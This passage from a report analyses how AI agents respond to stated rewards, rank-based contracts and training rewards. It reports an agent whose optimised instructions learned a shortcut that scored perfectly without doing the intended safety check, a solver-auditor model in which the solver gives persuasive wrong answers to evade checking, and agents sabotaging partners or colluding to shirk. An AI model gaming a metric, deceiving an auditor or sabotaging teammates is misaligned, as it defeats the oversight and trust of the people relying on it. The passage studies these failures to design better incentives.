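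## Testing whether AI agents respond to stated rewards

The people in these experiments kept the money they won, but a bonus promised in an AI agent's instructions can work only if the promise itself changes what the model does. Experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether it does. Some models follow stated payoffs closely when choosing between two listed actions, but promised rewards have had little effect on how hard models work at an open-ended task.

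### A game in which helping has a price

Malenfant turned Holmström's theory of free-riding into a text game. In the two-agent version, each agent has a list of options with visible values, and one option is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which. Each agent chooses between answering an easy question of its own, which earns it 0.35, and looking up its partner's unsafe option, which lowers its reward by k (the query cost). An agent that looks it up can post a warning on a shared board. Both agents then pick an option, and the team succeeds only if both pick their best safe options.

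To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script. If the tested agent helped, the team always succeeded, and if it answered its own question, the team always failed. Success was worth 1 in total, of which the agent received a share α. Helping therefore earned it α and cost it 0.35 + k, so an agent that maximised its own payoff would help only if its share exceeded

α* = 0.35 + k

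With a query cost of 0.10, for example, the threshold is 0.45. An agent with a 40% share loses 0.05 by helping, although the team gains 0.55. The same gap between private and joint benefit makes agents free-ride under equal shares.

Malenfant varied the share and the query cost over 3,015 decisions per model. Three of the five models tested this way started helping close to the predicted threshold: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. The table gives the average distance between the predicted share and the share at which each model started helping more than half the time. It also shows how often each model helped when helping would make it lose 0.05, break even or gain 0.05.

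| Model | Average error | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The other two models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every share and cost, so they had no threshold to measure. Muse still helped 23 percentage points more often when its share was high than when it was low. For Fable, the difference was about 5 points.

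Fable helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Opus in 46.3%. Neither had misunderstood the rules, since both correctly answered every question about which action had the higher payoff. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner away from the unsafe option. Opus helped only 14.8% of the time when the loss was 0.05, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger. Its small threshold error is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour away from the threshold.

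The word "unsafe" may have affected the models' behavior, because developers train models to prevent harm. A version of the game with a neutral label could show whether these models were being generous or cautious.

In the full game, the partner is another copy of the model, and an agent benefits from helping only if its partner also helps. If both help, each earns 0.65 − k, and if both answer their own questions, each earns 0.35. Both are therefore better off helping each other as long as the cost, k, is below 0.30. But once k exceeds 0.15, an agent whose partner helps does better by answering its own question.

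Sol did not free-ride at that point. It helped 98.9% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40, much as two agents would if they decided together. Opus behaved similarly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) also found that models tended to cooperate instead of playing a Nash equilibrium in games with several rounds where both sides could gain.

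Fable did the opposite. It had almost always helped the scripted partner, but in the full game it helped 55.6% of the time when helping was free and 5.6% at a cost of 0.15. Its teams never succeeded, even when helping was free. A principal therefore cannot assume that a model that helps in one setting will help in another, even when the payoffs are similar.

Malenfant's game supports one claim in the theory of ranking-based pay, that a larger private return can make an agent do more for the team. But the game has no ranking, and effort in it means helping a partner, which the efficient ranking contract does not reward.

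### A shortcut that replaced the effort

Malenfant also let the models improve their own instructions, without changing their weights, using a method called GEPA. The model reads the records and scores of its past games, proposes new instructions and keeps those that score better.

The success rate of Muse's teams rose from 22.2% to 100% of games. But the agents looked up the unsafe option in only 0.3% of cases, down from 51.1%. In this version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. The instructions never mentioned this, but the agents could infer it from the scores. In three separate runs, Muse arrived at the same rule of avoiding the highest-valued option and taking the next one.

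The rule worked well as long as the pattern held, because it brought success without the query cost. Malenfant then kept the optimised instructions and changed the game. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the visible values, Muse's success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option was unsafe, it fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games respectively, so the changed games were not too hard for it.

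Optimising Opus produced three sets of instructions, all of which succeeded every time in the original game. With the first set, the agent looked up the unsafe option in every case, while with the other two it almost never did. A principal who saw only the success rate could not have told the three sets apart. When the pattern changed, the first set still succeeded every time, but the other two failed as Muse had.

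Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains the instructions on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearance can solve them all. CREDIT also replays each game without the query and credits the query only if it improved the result by more than it cost. Under Muse's new instructions, the agent looked up the unsafe option every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

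Much of the effort was unnecessary. In the original game, Muse's query led to a better result than the best alternative in only 40.9% of cases, and in only 7.3% when the lowest-valued option was unsafe. A principal that wants useful effort therefore has to compare results with and without it, because Muse would have received a perfect score if queries were simply counted.

### Promised rewards on open tasks

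Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight short tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, one said there was no payment, and a control prompt did not mention money. Two more prompts, one with the payment and one without, told the model that it was a human participant. Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under all five prompts. The estimates are fairly precise and are consistent with an effect of roughly −1 to +2 percentage points.

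A reasoning model can vary how long it thinks before it answers, and each extra token uses more computation. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that models have no effort to adjust because each prompt starts a fixed computation. Their experiment left little room for thinking time to vary, because it limited answers to 2,048 tokens, including the thinking, and set models with adjustable effort to high. Four of the eight tasks were also so easy that average accuracy was at least 90%.

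The result also calls for caution because every prompt included an instruction to be as accurate as possible, and none penalized the model for thinking. An agent that loses nothing by making an effort should do its best with or without a bonus, so the theory would also predict no effect.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested something closer to a tournament. They first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough to predict about 94% of the models' other choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages. They told each model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was selected as the best.

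The models did not write reliably better for the outcomes they preferred, as they should have if these outcomes worked like prizes. In a fixed-prize tournament like the one described earlier, quadrupling the prize doubles effort. Here, three other models judged the work without knowing the prize, and they picked the version written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in preference did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

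When Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same and added a plain instruction to try hard, judged quality improved in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the judges preferred the work done with the instruction 76.8% of the time. This rules out the explanation that fits the results of *Artificial Effort*, that the models were already doing their best.

Length may explain part of the 76.8%, because the judges tended to favour longer texts and the instruction made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the essays 17 words longer. The improvement was smaller for translations, which leave less room for padding. The judges preferred the new version of these 61.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in four of the seven models.

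Other wording also changed the quality of the work. Work from a model described as "world-class" won 61.2% of comparisons against work from a model described as "skilled". When success would fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work written for no prize. The models therefore responded to the consequences stated in the prompt, but a more attractive prize did not make them write better. Since every prompt described a competition, the experiment cannot show whether competition itself makes a difference.

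In Su's test, mentioned earlier, half the prompts included a message about competition that told the model its bonus and continued employment depended on success. A small model with a fixed computing budget succeeded on 54 of 60 tasks without the message and 52 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

This is weak evidence that such messages don't work, because the model had failed only six tasks without the message. An improvement would have been statistically significant by the usual standard only if the model had passed all six with the message and still passed all the others. When a stronger model handled the more valuable tasks and failed tasks got a second attempt, the success rate was 100% with or without the message, so no improvement was possible.

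### Choosing an action and working harder

These results fit together if a stated payoff works mainly by showing a model which action to take. In Malenfant's game, the model can compare two numbers and pick the action with the higher one. A prize for the best essay offers no such comparison, because the prompt doesn't specify how much another round of revision would improve the chance of winning or how much work it would take. So a larger prize, unlike an instruction to try hard, doesn't point to any particular change in the work.

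*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check on this explanation because it tested both choice and effort in the same five models. Promising $1,000 for one of two tasks made models choose it more often. The same promise had mixed effects on effort and quality when models had to carry out a task, depending on the model, but telling a model that the task was pointless reliably made its answers shorter and worse.

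Their result on threatened losses doesn't fit as well. Threatening the models with losing money consistently lengthened their answers, and in all but one model it raised judged effort and quality more than promising a gain did. Wording about money can therefore affect open-ended work, at least in these older models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A threat may also act as a stronger instruction to take care. Nahum and colleagues did not charge for effort, so they could not test whether the models weighed a reward against a cost.

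Listing the actions is not always enough either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a team and told them to maximise the team's total revenue. Each agent needed information that others held, and agents lost nothing by sharing it. OpenAI's o3 still reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so its main failure was in sending information to others.

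Models that had withheld information shared it when they were offered a small bonus for each truthful piece. Sharing had previously made no difference to an agent's own payoff, and the bonus made it the better action. This fits the explanation that agents respond to stated rewards, although it also shows that a clear instruction to serve the team can fail where a stated payoff succeeds.

| Experiment | What the model could vary | Effect of the stated reward |
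|---|---|---|
| Malenfant | Whether to help a partner | Three of five models switched near the predicted share |
| Yadav and colleagues | Whether to share information | A small bonus increased sharing |
| Nahum and colleagues, choice | Which of two tasks to do | Models chose the rewarded task more often |
| Nahum and colleagues, task | Length and quality of the answer | Mixed for gains, more consistent for losses |
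| Belotti and colleagues | Accuracy on short problems | None detected, with little room for effort |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Quality of writing | None detected, although models could do better |
| Su | Success on office tasks | None detected, with little room to improve |

The studies also differ in their models and payoffs. None of the three models that followed Malenfant's threshold was tested on the open tasks, so the difference in results could come from the models, though Nahum and colleagues' results make it less likely that the models are the whole explanation. Malenfant's payoffs also included both the benefit and the cost of helping, while the open tasks stated only a benefit. No experiment has yet given one model the same benefits and costs with and without a list of actions.

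Disbelief is a less convincing explanation. A model might ignore a promised $1,000 because nobody can pay it, but nobody delivered the points in Malenfant's game either.

If the explanation is right, a principal that wants stated rewards to affect effort should let the agent choose how much effort to make. It could offer the agent several token budgets, state the cost and expected benefit of each, and have software enforce the agent's choice. For an open task without these options, the evidence favours telling the agent to work thoroughly and giving it enough computing power to do so.

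### What a direct test would look like

No published experiment appears to have told AI agents that they would divide a joint output by rank and then measured their effort, though several come close. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), ten agents each choose an effort from 0 to 10 in a game where the lowest effort matters most. The study relates behaviour in games like this to team performance on scientific work, but it doesn't reward agents by rank.

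In *neuralFOMO* (2025), models divide points after learning that they are ahead of or behind another model. This tests their reaction to rank, but their rewards don't depend on it. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) has groups of agents compete in prisoner's dilemmas, where each agent chooses whether to cooperate. It ranks the groups, and the agents have no task that they could do more or less thoroughly.

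A direct test needs effort that the experimenter can count and the agent cannot fake by writing more. For example, two agents could each receive 20 entries in a database to check against source documents. An agent's effort, e, is the number of entries for which it opens the source and records the correct value. Each checked entry adds 10 points to the team's output, and the agent pays e²/2 points for its effort. This reproduces the running example with a = 10, for which the share formula predicts an effort of

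e = 5 + 5r(2s − 1)

Software can draw the winner at random with the probabilities from Tullock's formula, so that the experimenter knows r exactly. The instructions should explain the payoffs in full, including how the software picks the winner, and ask each agent to maximise its own points. The test would have six conditions:

| Condition | How the winner is chosen | Winner's and loser's shares | Predicted effort |
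|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | No winner | 50/50 | 5 |
| Coin toss | At random, whatever the effort | 75/25 | 5 |
| Small gap | Ranking with r = 2 | 60/40 | 7 |
| Efficient gap | Ranking with r = 2 | 75/25 | 10 |
| Large gap | Ranking with r = 2 | 90/10 | 13 |
| Winner takes all | Ranking with r = 1 | 100/0 | 10 |

The coin toss is the most important control. It has the same shares and the same talk of winning and losing as the efficient gap, but extra effort does not improve an agent's chances. If effort is equally high in both conditions, the agents are reacting to the language of competition rather than the incentive.

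The number of entries an agent checks in each condition would also reveal other motives. An agent that maximised the team's points instead of its own would check 10 entries in every condition. An agent that finished whatever it was given would check all 20, even under equal shares, where it would end with −75 points if its partner checked five. Neither agent free-rides, so a ranking could not improve its effort.

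Each condition should come in two versions. In one, the agent announces how many entries it will check, and software holds it to that number. In the other, it works through the list and stops when it likes. The payoffs are identical, so comparing the versions would show whether models respond better to a choice than to an open task. The open version also needs a seventh condition, with equal shares and an instruction to be as thorough as possible, to confirm that effort can change at all.

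In the first round, the agent's partner should be a script that exerts the effort predicted for each condition. Two live agents might cooperate under equal shares, as Sol and Opus did in Malenfant's game, and the experimenter could not then tell whether they had failed to respond to the incentives or had chosen to cooperate. A second round with live agents would show how much free-riding there is for a ranking to correct. Before either round, the experimenter should check that the model can work out which of two efforts earns more, because a model that cannot do the arithmetic may depart from the predicted effort for that reason alone.

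The theory predicts that agents will check five more entries with the efficient gap than with the coin toss. With 100 runs per condition and a standard deviation of three entries, the experiment would measure this difference to within about 0.8 entries. The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as failure. A reasonable rule is that the theory fails for a model if the instruction to be thorough raises effort but the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below 2.5 entries, half the predicted value.

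If that happened only in the open version, a principal could still use the contract by letting agents choose their budgets from a menu. If it happened in both, writing the contract into the instructions would be pointless for that model, though the contract could still work for firms that receive real money. Effort might also rise with the gap without matching the predicted 7, 10 and 13. The principal could then use a ranking to increase effort but would have to find the right share by trial instead of from the formula.

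A model that passed would still have to show the same response in work that is harder to quantify. The experimenter could have the agents write parts of a report, replace the software's draw with a judge of measured precision, and charge for tokens. The simple formula would no longer give exact efforts, since extra tokens may not improve a report at a steady rate. But agents should still use more tokens when the judge decides who gets the larger share than when a coin flip does. If a model used the same number in both cases, that would be evidence against using the contract for its intended kind of work.

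## Using rankings as a training reward

A training reward changes the model's weights, unlike a bonus promised in the instructions. The reward normally has to be a number, and a judge that only ranks doesn't provide one. This doesn't matter for one common family of training methods, because they use only the differences between attempts at the same task.

### From a ranking to a training signal

The best-known of these methods is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how it works:

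1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A judge or a checking program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's *advantage*.
5. It changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far one update can move the model.

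*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for answer i as

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the reward R_i is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same formula can process a ranking. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, give the best answer 1, the worst 0, and those in between equally spaced values. The table shows both versions for four answers.

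| Answer | Reward, right or wrong | Advantage | Reward, ranked | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.34 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The advantages always sum to zero, because the algorithm has subtracted the average.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when a judge's scores are close together. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 become advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If the judge's scores are only accurate to 0.01, the model is learning from noise. In an example from *ArenaRL*, a judge's repeated scores for the same attempt varied about as much as its scores for different attempts.

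A ranking doesn't automatically solve this. The top answer gets 1.34 even if all four are equally good and the judge orders them at random. Ranking helps only if the judge compares answers more precisely than it scores them, which depends on the judge and the task.

Ranking does remove another quirk, that the size of a right answer's advantage depends on how many answers are right. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, but if four are right, each gets only 1. A lone right or wrong answer therefore has an outsized effect on training. With a full ranking, the rewards have the same spread for every question.

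### A contest without teammates

GRPO's advantages sum to zero, like the transfers from losers to winners in a budget-balanced contest. But the answers GRPO compares are separate attempts by one model, and none of them affects the quality of the others. They have no joint output to divide and no partner's work to free-ride on. All of them update the same weights, so any gain goes to the shared model rather than to the winning attempt.

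Normalizing the rewards also removes the effect of the winner's share, whose exact size matters in the partnership theory. Suppose the better of two answers gets a reward of 0.75 and the other gets 0.25. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same advantages.

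*OR Else* (2026) mentions research finding that GRPO's standard formula can even favour longer responses. A developer who wants efficient effort therefore has to subtract a token penalty from the reward and decide how many tokens a higher rank is worth. The ranking doesn't provide that number, so the developer needs to know the value of effort, as a principal does when setting fixed prizes.

### Training on tournaments

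Ranking-based training has so far been most useful for work without a correct answer. *ArenaRL* cites two methods from 2025. Writing-Zero compared each text with a randomly chosen alternative, and Pref-GRPO rewarded each image based on how many others in its group it beat.

Comparing every pair of attempts takes a lot of computation when each attempt is a long report. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, but the tournament that *ArenaRL* recommends needs only 14 comparisons. The model makes one attempt with its randomness turned off, and the judge compares the other seven with it to get a provisional order. A knockout then pairs the strongest attempts with the weakest. In travel planning, plans from a model trained this way beat reference plans from stronger commercial models 32.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for a model trained by comparing every pair.

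The model trained in the main experiments has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The first column shows its results before reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Before | After GRPO with absolute scores | After tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plans: wins against reference | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Research reports: wins against reference | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Research reports: share completed | 32% | 17% | 99% |
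| Writing: average score | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

These gains are large, but ranking may not explain all of them. The judge that gave absolute scores received only the final answers, while the tournament judge also received the reasoning and tool use. The win rates for research reports cover only completed reports, and the model trained on absolute scores completed 17 out of 100.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. The methods it compares used the same judge, starting model and number of attempts, and differed only in how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards. In the tournament method, attempts enter repeated tournaments with random groupings and earn a point for each round they win. The best version of this method scored 55.09 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 50.71 for the best method based on absolute scores and 50.57 for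 comparing every pair.

That lead of more than four points is probably inflated, because it comes from the best of ten tournament settings. Four of the ten scored below the best absolute method, and all ten averaged 51.8. The scores also vary in a way that suggests chance. In knockouts between pairs, repeating the tournament three times gave 47.81 and repeating it four times gave 55.04. Four repeats use 28 comparisons, the same number as comparing every pair once, so it is hard to see why they should score 4.5 points higher. The judging model that supplied the rewards also graded this test, although *Tournament-GRPO* reports that the method also worked when other judges graded it.

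The clearest evidence against absolute scores comes from training in which the judge gave each report a single overall score. The model improved from 32.13 to 38.60 in the first round, then fell back to 32.14 in the second.

A developer who trains a model on rankings cannot tell from the rewards whether the model is improving, because every ranking has a first and a last place however good the outputs are. The developer has to test the model separately, for instance against a fixed set of reference answers.

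### One reward for the whole team

Training a team also raises the question of which member deserves the reward, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. They have studied it much less for teams than for single models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 56 core methods, of which only four are for multiple agents.

The simplest method gives every member the same reward, such as 1 if the team's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This resembles the equal shares that led to free-riding, but the reward is only a number, so the developer can give all of it to every agent instead of dividing it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) also treats rewards for AI agents as free and unlimited. In the running example with a = 10, the developer can credit each of two agents with the whole output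 instead of half. Each agent then gains 10 from an extra unit of its own effort, so its best choice is the efficient effort of 10. Holmström's theorem doesn't apply because the rewards don't have to add up to the output.

A shared reward still gives the algorithm little information about each agent's contribution. If nine agents work well and the tenth does nothing, the reward reinforces what all ten did. With enough attempts, the algorithm could detect that the tenth agent's work would have helped, but variation in the other nine agents' work makes this difficult.

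Such a *lazy agent* can make a team perform worse than a single agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a planner and a reasoner with a shared reward, and the pair averaged 51.97 across seven sets of mathematics problems, while a single agent trained on its own averaged 55.08. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses helped only a little.

The training formula favoured short exchanges because one of its terms divides by the number of turns. Each turn of a successful two-turn exchange counts twice as much as a turn of a successful four-turn exchange, and a reasoning agent can keep the exchange short by copying the planner. Zhang and colleagues say that the bias also favours short exchanges when the answer is wrong. Their formula seems to imply the opposite, since dividing by fewer turns also makes the penalty for each turn larger when a short exchange fails.

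Their remedy removes the division and rewards each step for its influence on the next. To measure influence, they hide a step from the model and see how much the probability of the following step changes, then average the result over similar steps in other attempts. They also reward the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when this helps. The pair's average rose to 58.43, above that of the single agent. However, a mistake can influence a partner's next step as much as a good idea can, so the reward for the final answer is still needed to distinguish them.

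### What the team would have achieved without a member

A *difference reward* measures usefulness more directly. It equals the team's result minus the result the team would have had without the agent. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, instead averages what the agent adds over every order in which the members could have joined. With two agents, as in *Shapley-Coop* (2025), there are only two orders, so agent 1's Shapley value is

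½[V(1) + V(1 and 2) − V(2)]

where V is the value of what the agents in brackets produce. Suppose two agents together write a report worth 100. Their credit depends on what each could have done alone.

| | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Difference rewards | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 70 | 30 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 |
| Each makes the other more useful | 60 | 20 | 80 and 40 | 70 and 30 |
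| Both do the same work | 100 | 100 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |

Difference rewards can add up to more or less than the output, whereas Shapley values always add up to it exactly. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) cites this exact sum as a reason to use Shapley values for teams of language models.

Balancing the budget can bring back the usual problem of free-riding. The amount that a difference reward subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's own effort, so the agent gains the full value of anything it adds. A Shapley value gives the same incentive when contributions simply add up. But if two agents can each produce nothing alone, each gets half the output, and therefore only half the value of its extra effort.

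*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tested this kind of credit on a planner that assigns searches and other subtasks to workers. Its method, SHARP, hides one worker's contribution and checks whether the team's answer is still right. This gives each worker a difference reward, although the paper refers to Shapley values. The planner gets credit for the average positive contribution of its workers. All members also receive the shared reward and a reward for valid tool use.

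SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best team trained on a shared reward and 27.89 for a single trained agent. On one benchmark of multi-step questions, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.00 to 47.60, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00, and crediting both raised it to 50.76. Even after training, only 13.0% of the workers' contributions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 4.4% did the reverse. The rest made no difference, perhaps because some workers duplicated what others had found.

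More elaborate ways of assigning credit don't always work better. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) used credit to decide which past experience a team should store and reuse, without changing any model weights. Shapley values did poorly at ranking the right answer first or in the top three. They gave more credit to habits that helped a little in many situations, such as integrating other agents' comments, and less to the few steps that decided the answer.

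### Which rewards need a score

| Reward | Results to evaluate for ten agents | Is a comparison enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward for everyone | 1 per attempt | Yes, by ranking several attempts by the whole team |
| Difference rewards | 11 | Only to tell whether a member helped, not how much |
| Shapley values | 1,023 | No |
| Ranking the members | 1, plus a ranking of the contributions | Yes |

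A developer without a score could have the whole team attempt a task eight times, rank the results, and give every member the advantage calculated from each attempt's rank. To find lazy members, it could run the team without one member and ask a judge whether the smaller team's report is better than the full team's. If the smaller team wins half the time, the missing member probably adds nothing. The planner-and-reasoner pair and SHARP both trained on questions with known answers, so neither shows how well this would work.

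Ranking the members against each other takes less computation than repeatedly rerunning the team, but it gives less information. If both agents do the same work, a judge would still have to put one of them first, although the team could do without either one as long as it kept the other.

### When the winner and the loser are the same model

In both of those teams, all members share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that in competitive settings this amounts to a model playing against itself. If a judge ranks two such teammates, training makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely in the same model, so neither teammate gains an advantage over the other and both learn to write more like the winner.

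The training signal can also vanish. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing about strategy if one output counts as both winner and loser in the same group. This can happen when a model writes the moves for both sides of a game in a single text. The text gets a positive advantage for one side and an equal negative one for the other, so the two cancel. The proof doesn't cover teammates who write separate texts.

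Measuring teammates with different jobs against one overall average also makes training noisy. Suppose an analyst outranks an editor 80% of the time, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0. The overall average is 0.5, so the editor's usual loss counts as −0.5, even when the editing is good. *SPIRAL* (2025), *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) instead compare each role with its own average, so the editor's usual loss counts as only −0.2 and its occasional win as +0.8.

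Sharing weights doesn't by itself prevent free-riding. If the algorithm adjusts each role according to that role's own reward, it searches for an effort level at which neither role would gain by changing its effort alone. Suppose each role in the running example receives half the output and is penalized for its own effort. The shared model then settles at an effort of 5, just as two selfish agents would. The 75/25 contract with r = 2 would raise this to 10, but so would rewarding each role with the team's whole surplus. A developer who trains the entire team therefore seldom needs a ranking to correct incentives, but does need one when nobody can score the result.

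### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

These predictions assume that training reaches an equilibrium. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases an approach to AI safety on a similar idea. It treats alignment as a problem of designing rewards for several interacting models so that good behaviour results, as an economist might design fines and inspections. The paper uses "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, and doesn't assume that a model thinks about its rewards.

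In their model, a solver can give an honest answer or a persuasive wrong one, and an auditor decides whether to check it. Suppose a wrong answer always earns the solver 2, but the solver also receives a penalty of 10 if the auditor checks it. The auditor gains 10 for catching a wrong answer and loses 1 for each audit. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of answers, which makes the solver indifferent between honesty and cheating. The solver is honest 90% of the time, which makes the auditor indifferent about checking. Doubling the solver's penalty lowers the audit rate to 10% but leaves honesty at 90%, so the developer has to make auditing more rewarding to get more honesty.

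Agarwal and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one to write code and one to look for bugs. After each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good results. The share of responses that contained wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while the best of the other methods ended at 59.8%. On a separate benchmark, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% under a fixed reward for correct code, but the code-writing model declined to answer more often and solved fewer tasks overall. Each method had only one training run.

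This is evidence that the rewards of interacting models matter, but not that training reaches the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the equilibrium is generally unstable. When the solver is honest more than 90% of the time, audits stop being worthwhile and the auditor learns to skip them. Cheating then becomes worthwhile again, and the auditor has to resume checking. The controller keeps changing the rewards to hold the models near a better point, where the solver is honest and the auditor rarely checks, even though that point is not an equilibrium. A useful test would be to freeze the rewards once the solver is doing well, continue training and see whether its behaviour deteriorates.

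Contests over a prize seem to be more stable. *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (Ghosh and Goldberg, 2023) studies agents that take turns switching to the effort that is best given the others' current effort. Identical agents quickly reach the equilibrium, but two agents with different costs may never do so. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) extends the result for identical agents to rising marginal costs. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) reports that agents who adjust gradually converge even when their costs differ. This is encouraging because training is also gradual, but these results are for fixed prizes.

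The output-sharing contract is stable in the running example too. Near the efficient point, an agent that puts in one unit too much loses about 1 on its last unit, and a small change in its partner's effort doesn't change that. If each agent repeatedly adjusts its effort by a tenth of its gain or loss on the last unit, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. This holds at any ranking precision, provided the winner's share is set correctly for that precision.

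It holds even at r = 8, where efficient effort is not an equilibrium because an agent gains by cutting its effort from 10 to about 4.4. Small cuts lower its payoff, so an algorithm that tries only small changes would stay at 10. Training can therefore do better than the equilibrium theory predicts, at least until the model tries a large cut.

The general theory gives less reason for confidence. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) proves that agents that each follow their own gradient will almost certainly miss some equilibria and may cycle. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) found in experiments that language models rarely settled on an equilibrium of classic games without further training. Trained models tended to do so in coordination games, but struggled in another game even when they could communicate. *Reasonably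 reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers a more optimistic proof for repeated games, but its agents approach equilibrium by reasoning about past play, without changing their weights.

It is also unclear whose payoffs the equilibrium should describe. Bergemann and colleagues offer three ways to understand an AI agent's preferences: as whatever training has reinforced, as a shorthand for consistent behaviour, or as a standard that agents competing in markets will have to approach. A developer can put the training rewards into the formula only on the first reading, and even then the resulting preferences may be opaque. Their framework also treats preferences as fixed, whereas training changes them.

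A developer should therefore use the equilibrium to choose the first set of rewards, then check what effort level training produces when it starts from low effort and from high effort. The check has to come before deployment. A model trained under a 75/25 split won't necessarily change its effort when a client offers 60/40, because its weights stay the same until it is retrained.

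## Preventing sabotage, collusion and work aimed at the judge

An agent could damage its partner's work, agree with its partner that neither will try hard, or put its effort into whatever impresses the judge. A firm might have its agents do these things for money, and training might reward a model for doing them. So far, this report has assumed that an agent can improve its rank only by doing more useful work.

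### Sabotage

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews models in which each contestant can spend resources on harming rivals as well as on its own work. The benefit of harming a rival grows with the gap between the prizes. Contestants work less when they expect sabotage, and the best may not enter.

In most of these models the prize is fixed, so the saboteur loses nothing when output falls. A team that divides its own output is different. Take the running example, and let g be the gap between the winner's and the loser's shares. If agent 1 destroys one unit of its partner's work, it loses its half of the unit's value, a/2. Its better chance of coming first is worth arg/2. The net gain is

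a(rg − 1)/2

The efficient contract sets rg = 1, so the gain from sabotage is zero, and an agent ends up worse off if the sabotage takes any effort. If the gap is wider than 1/r, sabotage starts to benefit the agent. A fixed prize with the efficient gap is worse, because an agent then gains the full a by destroying a unit of its partner's work, as much as by producing a unit of its own.

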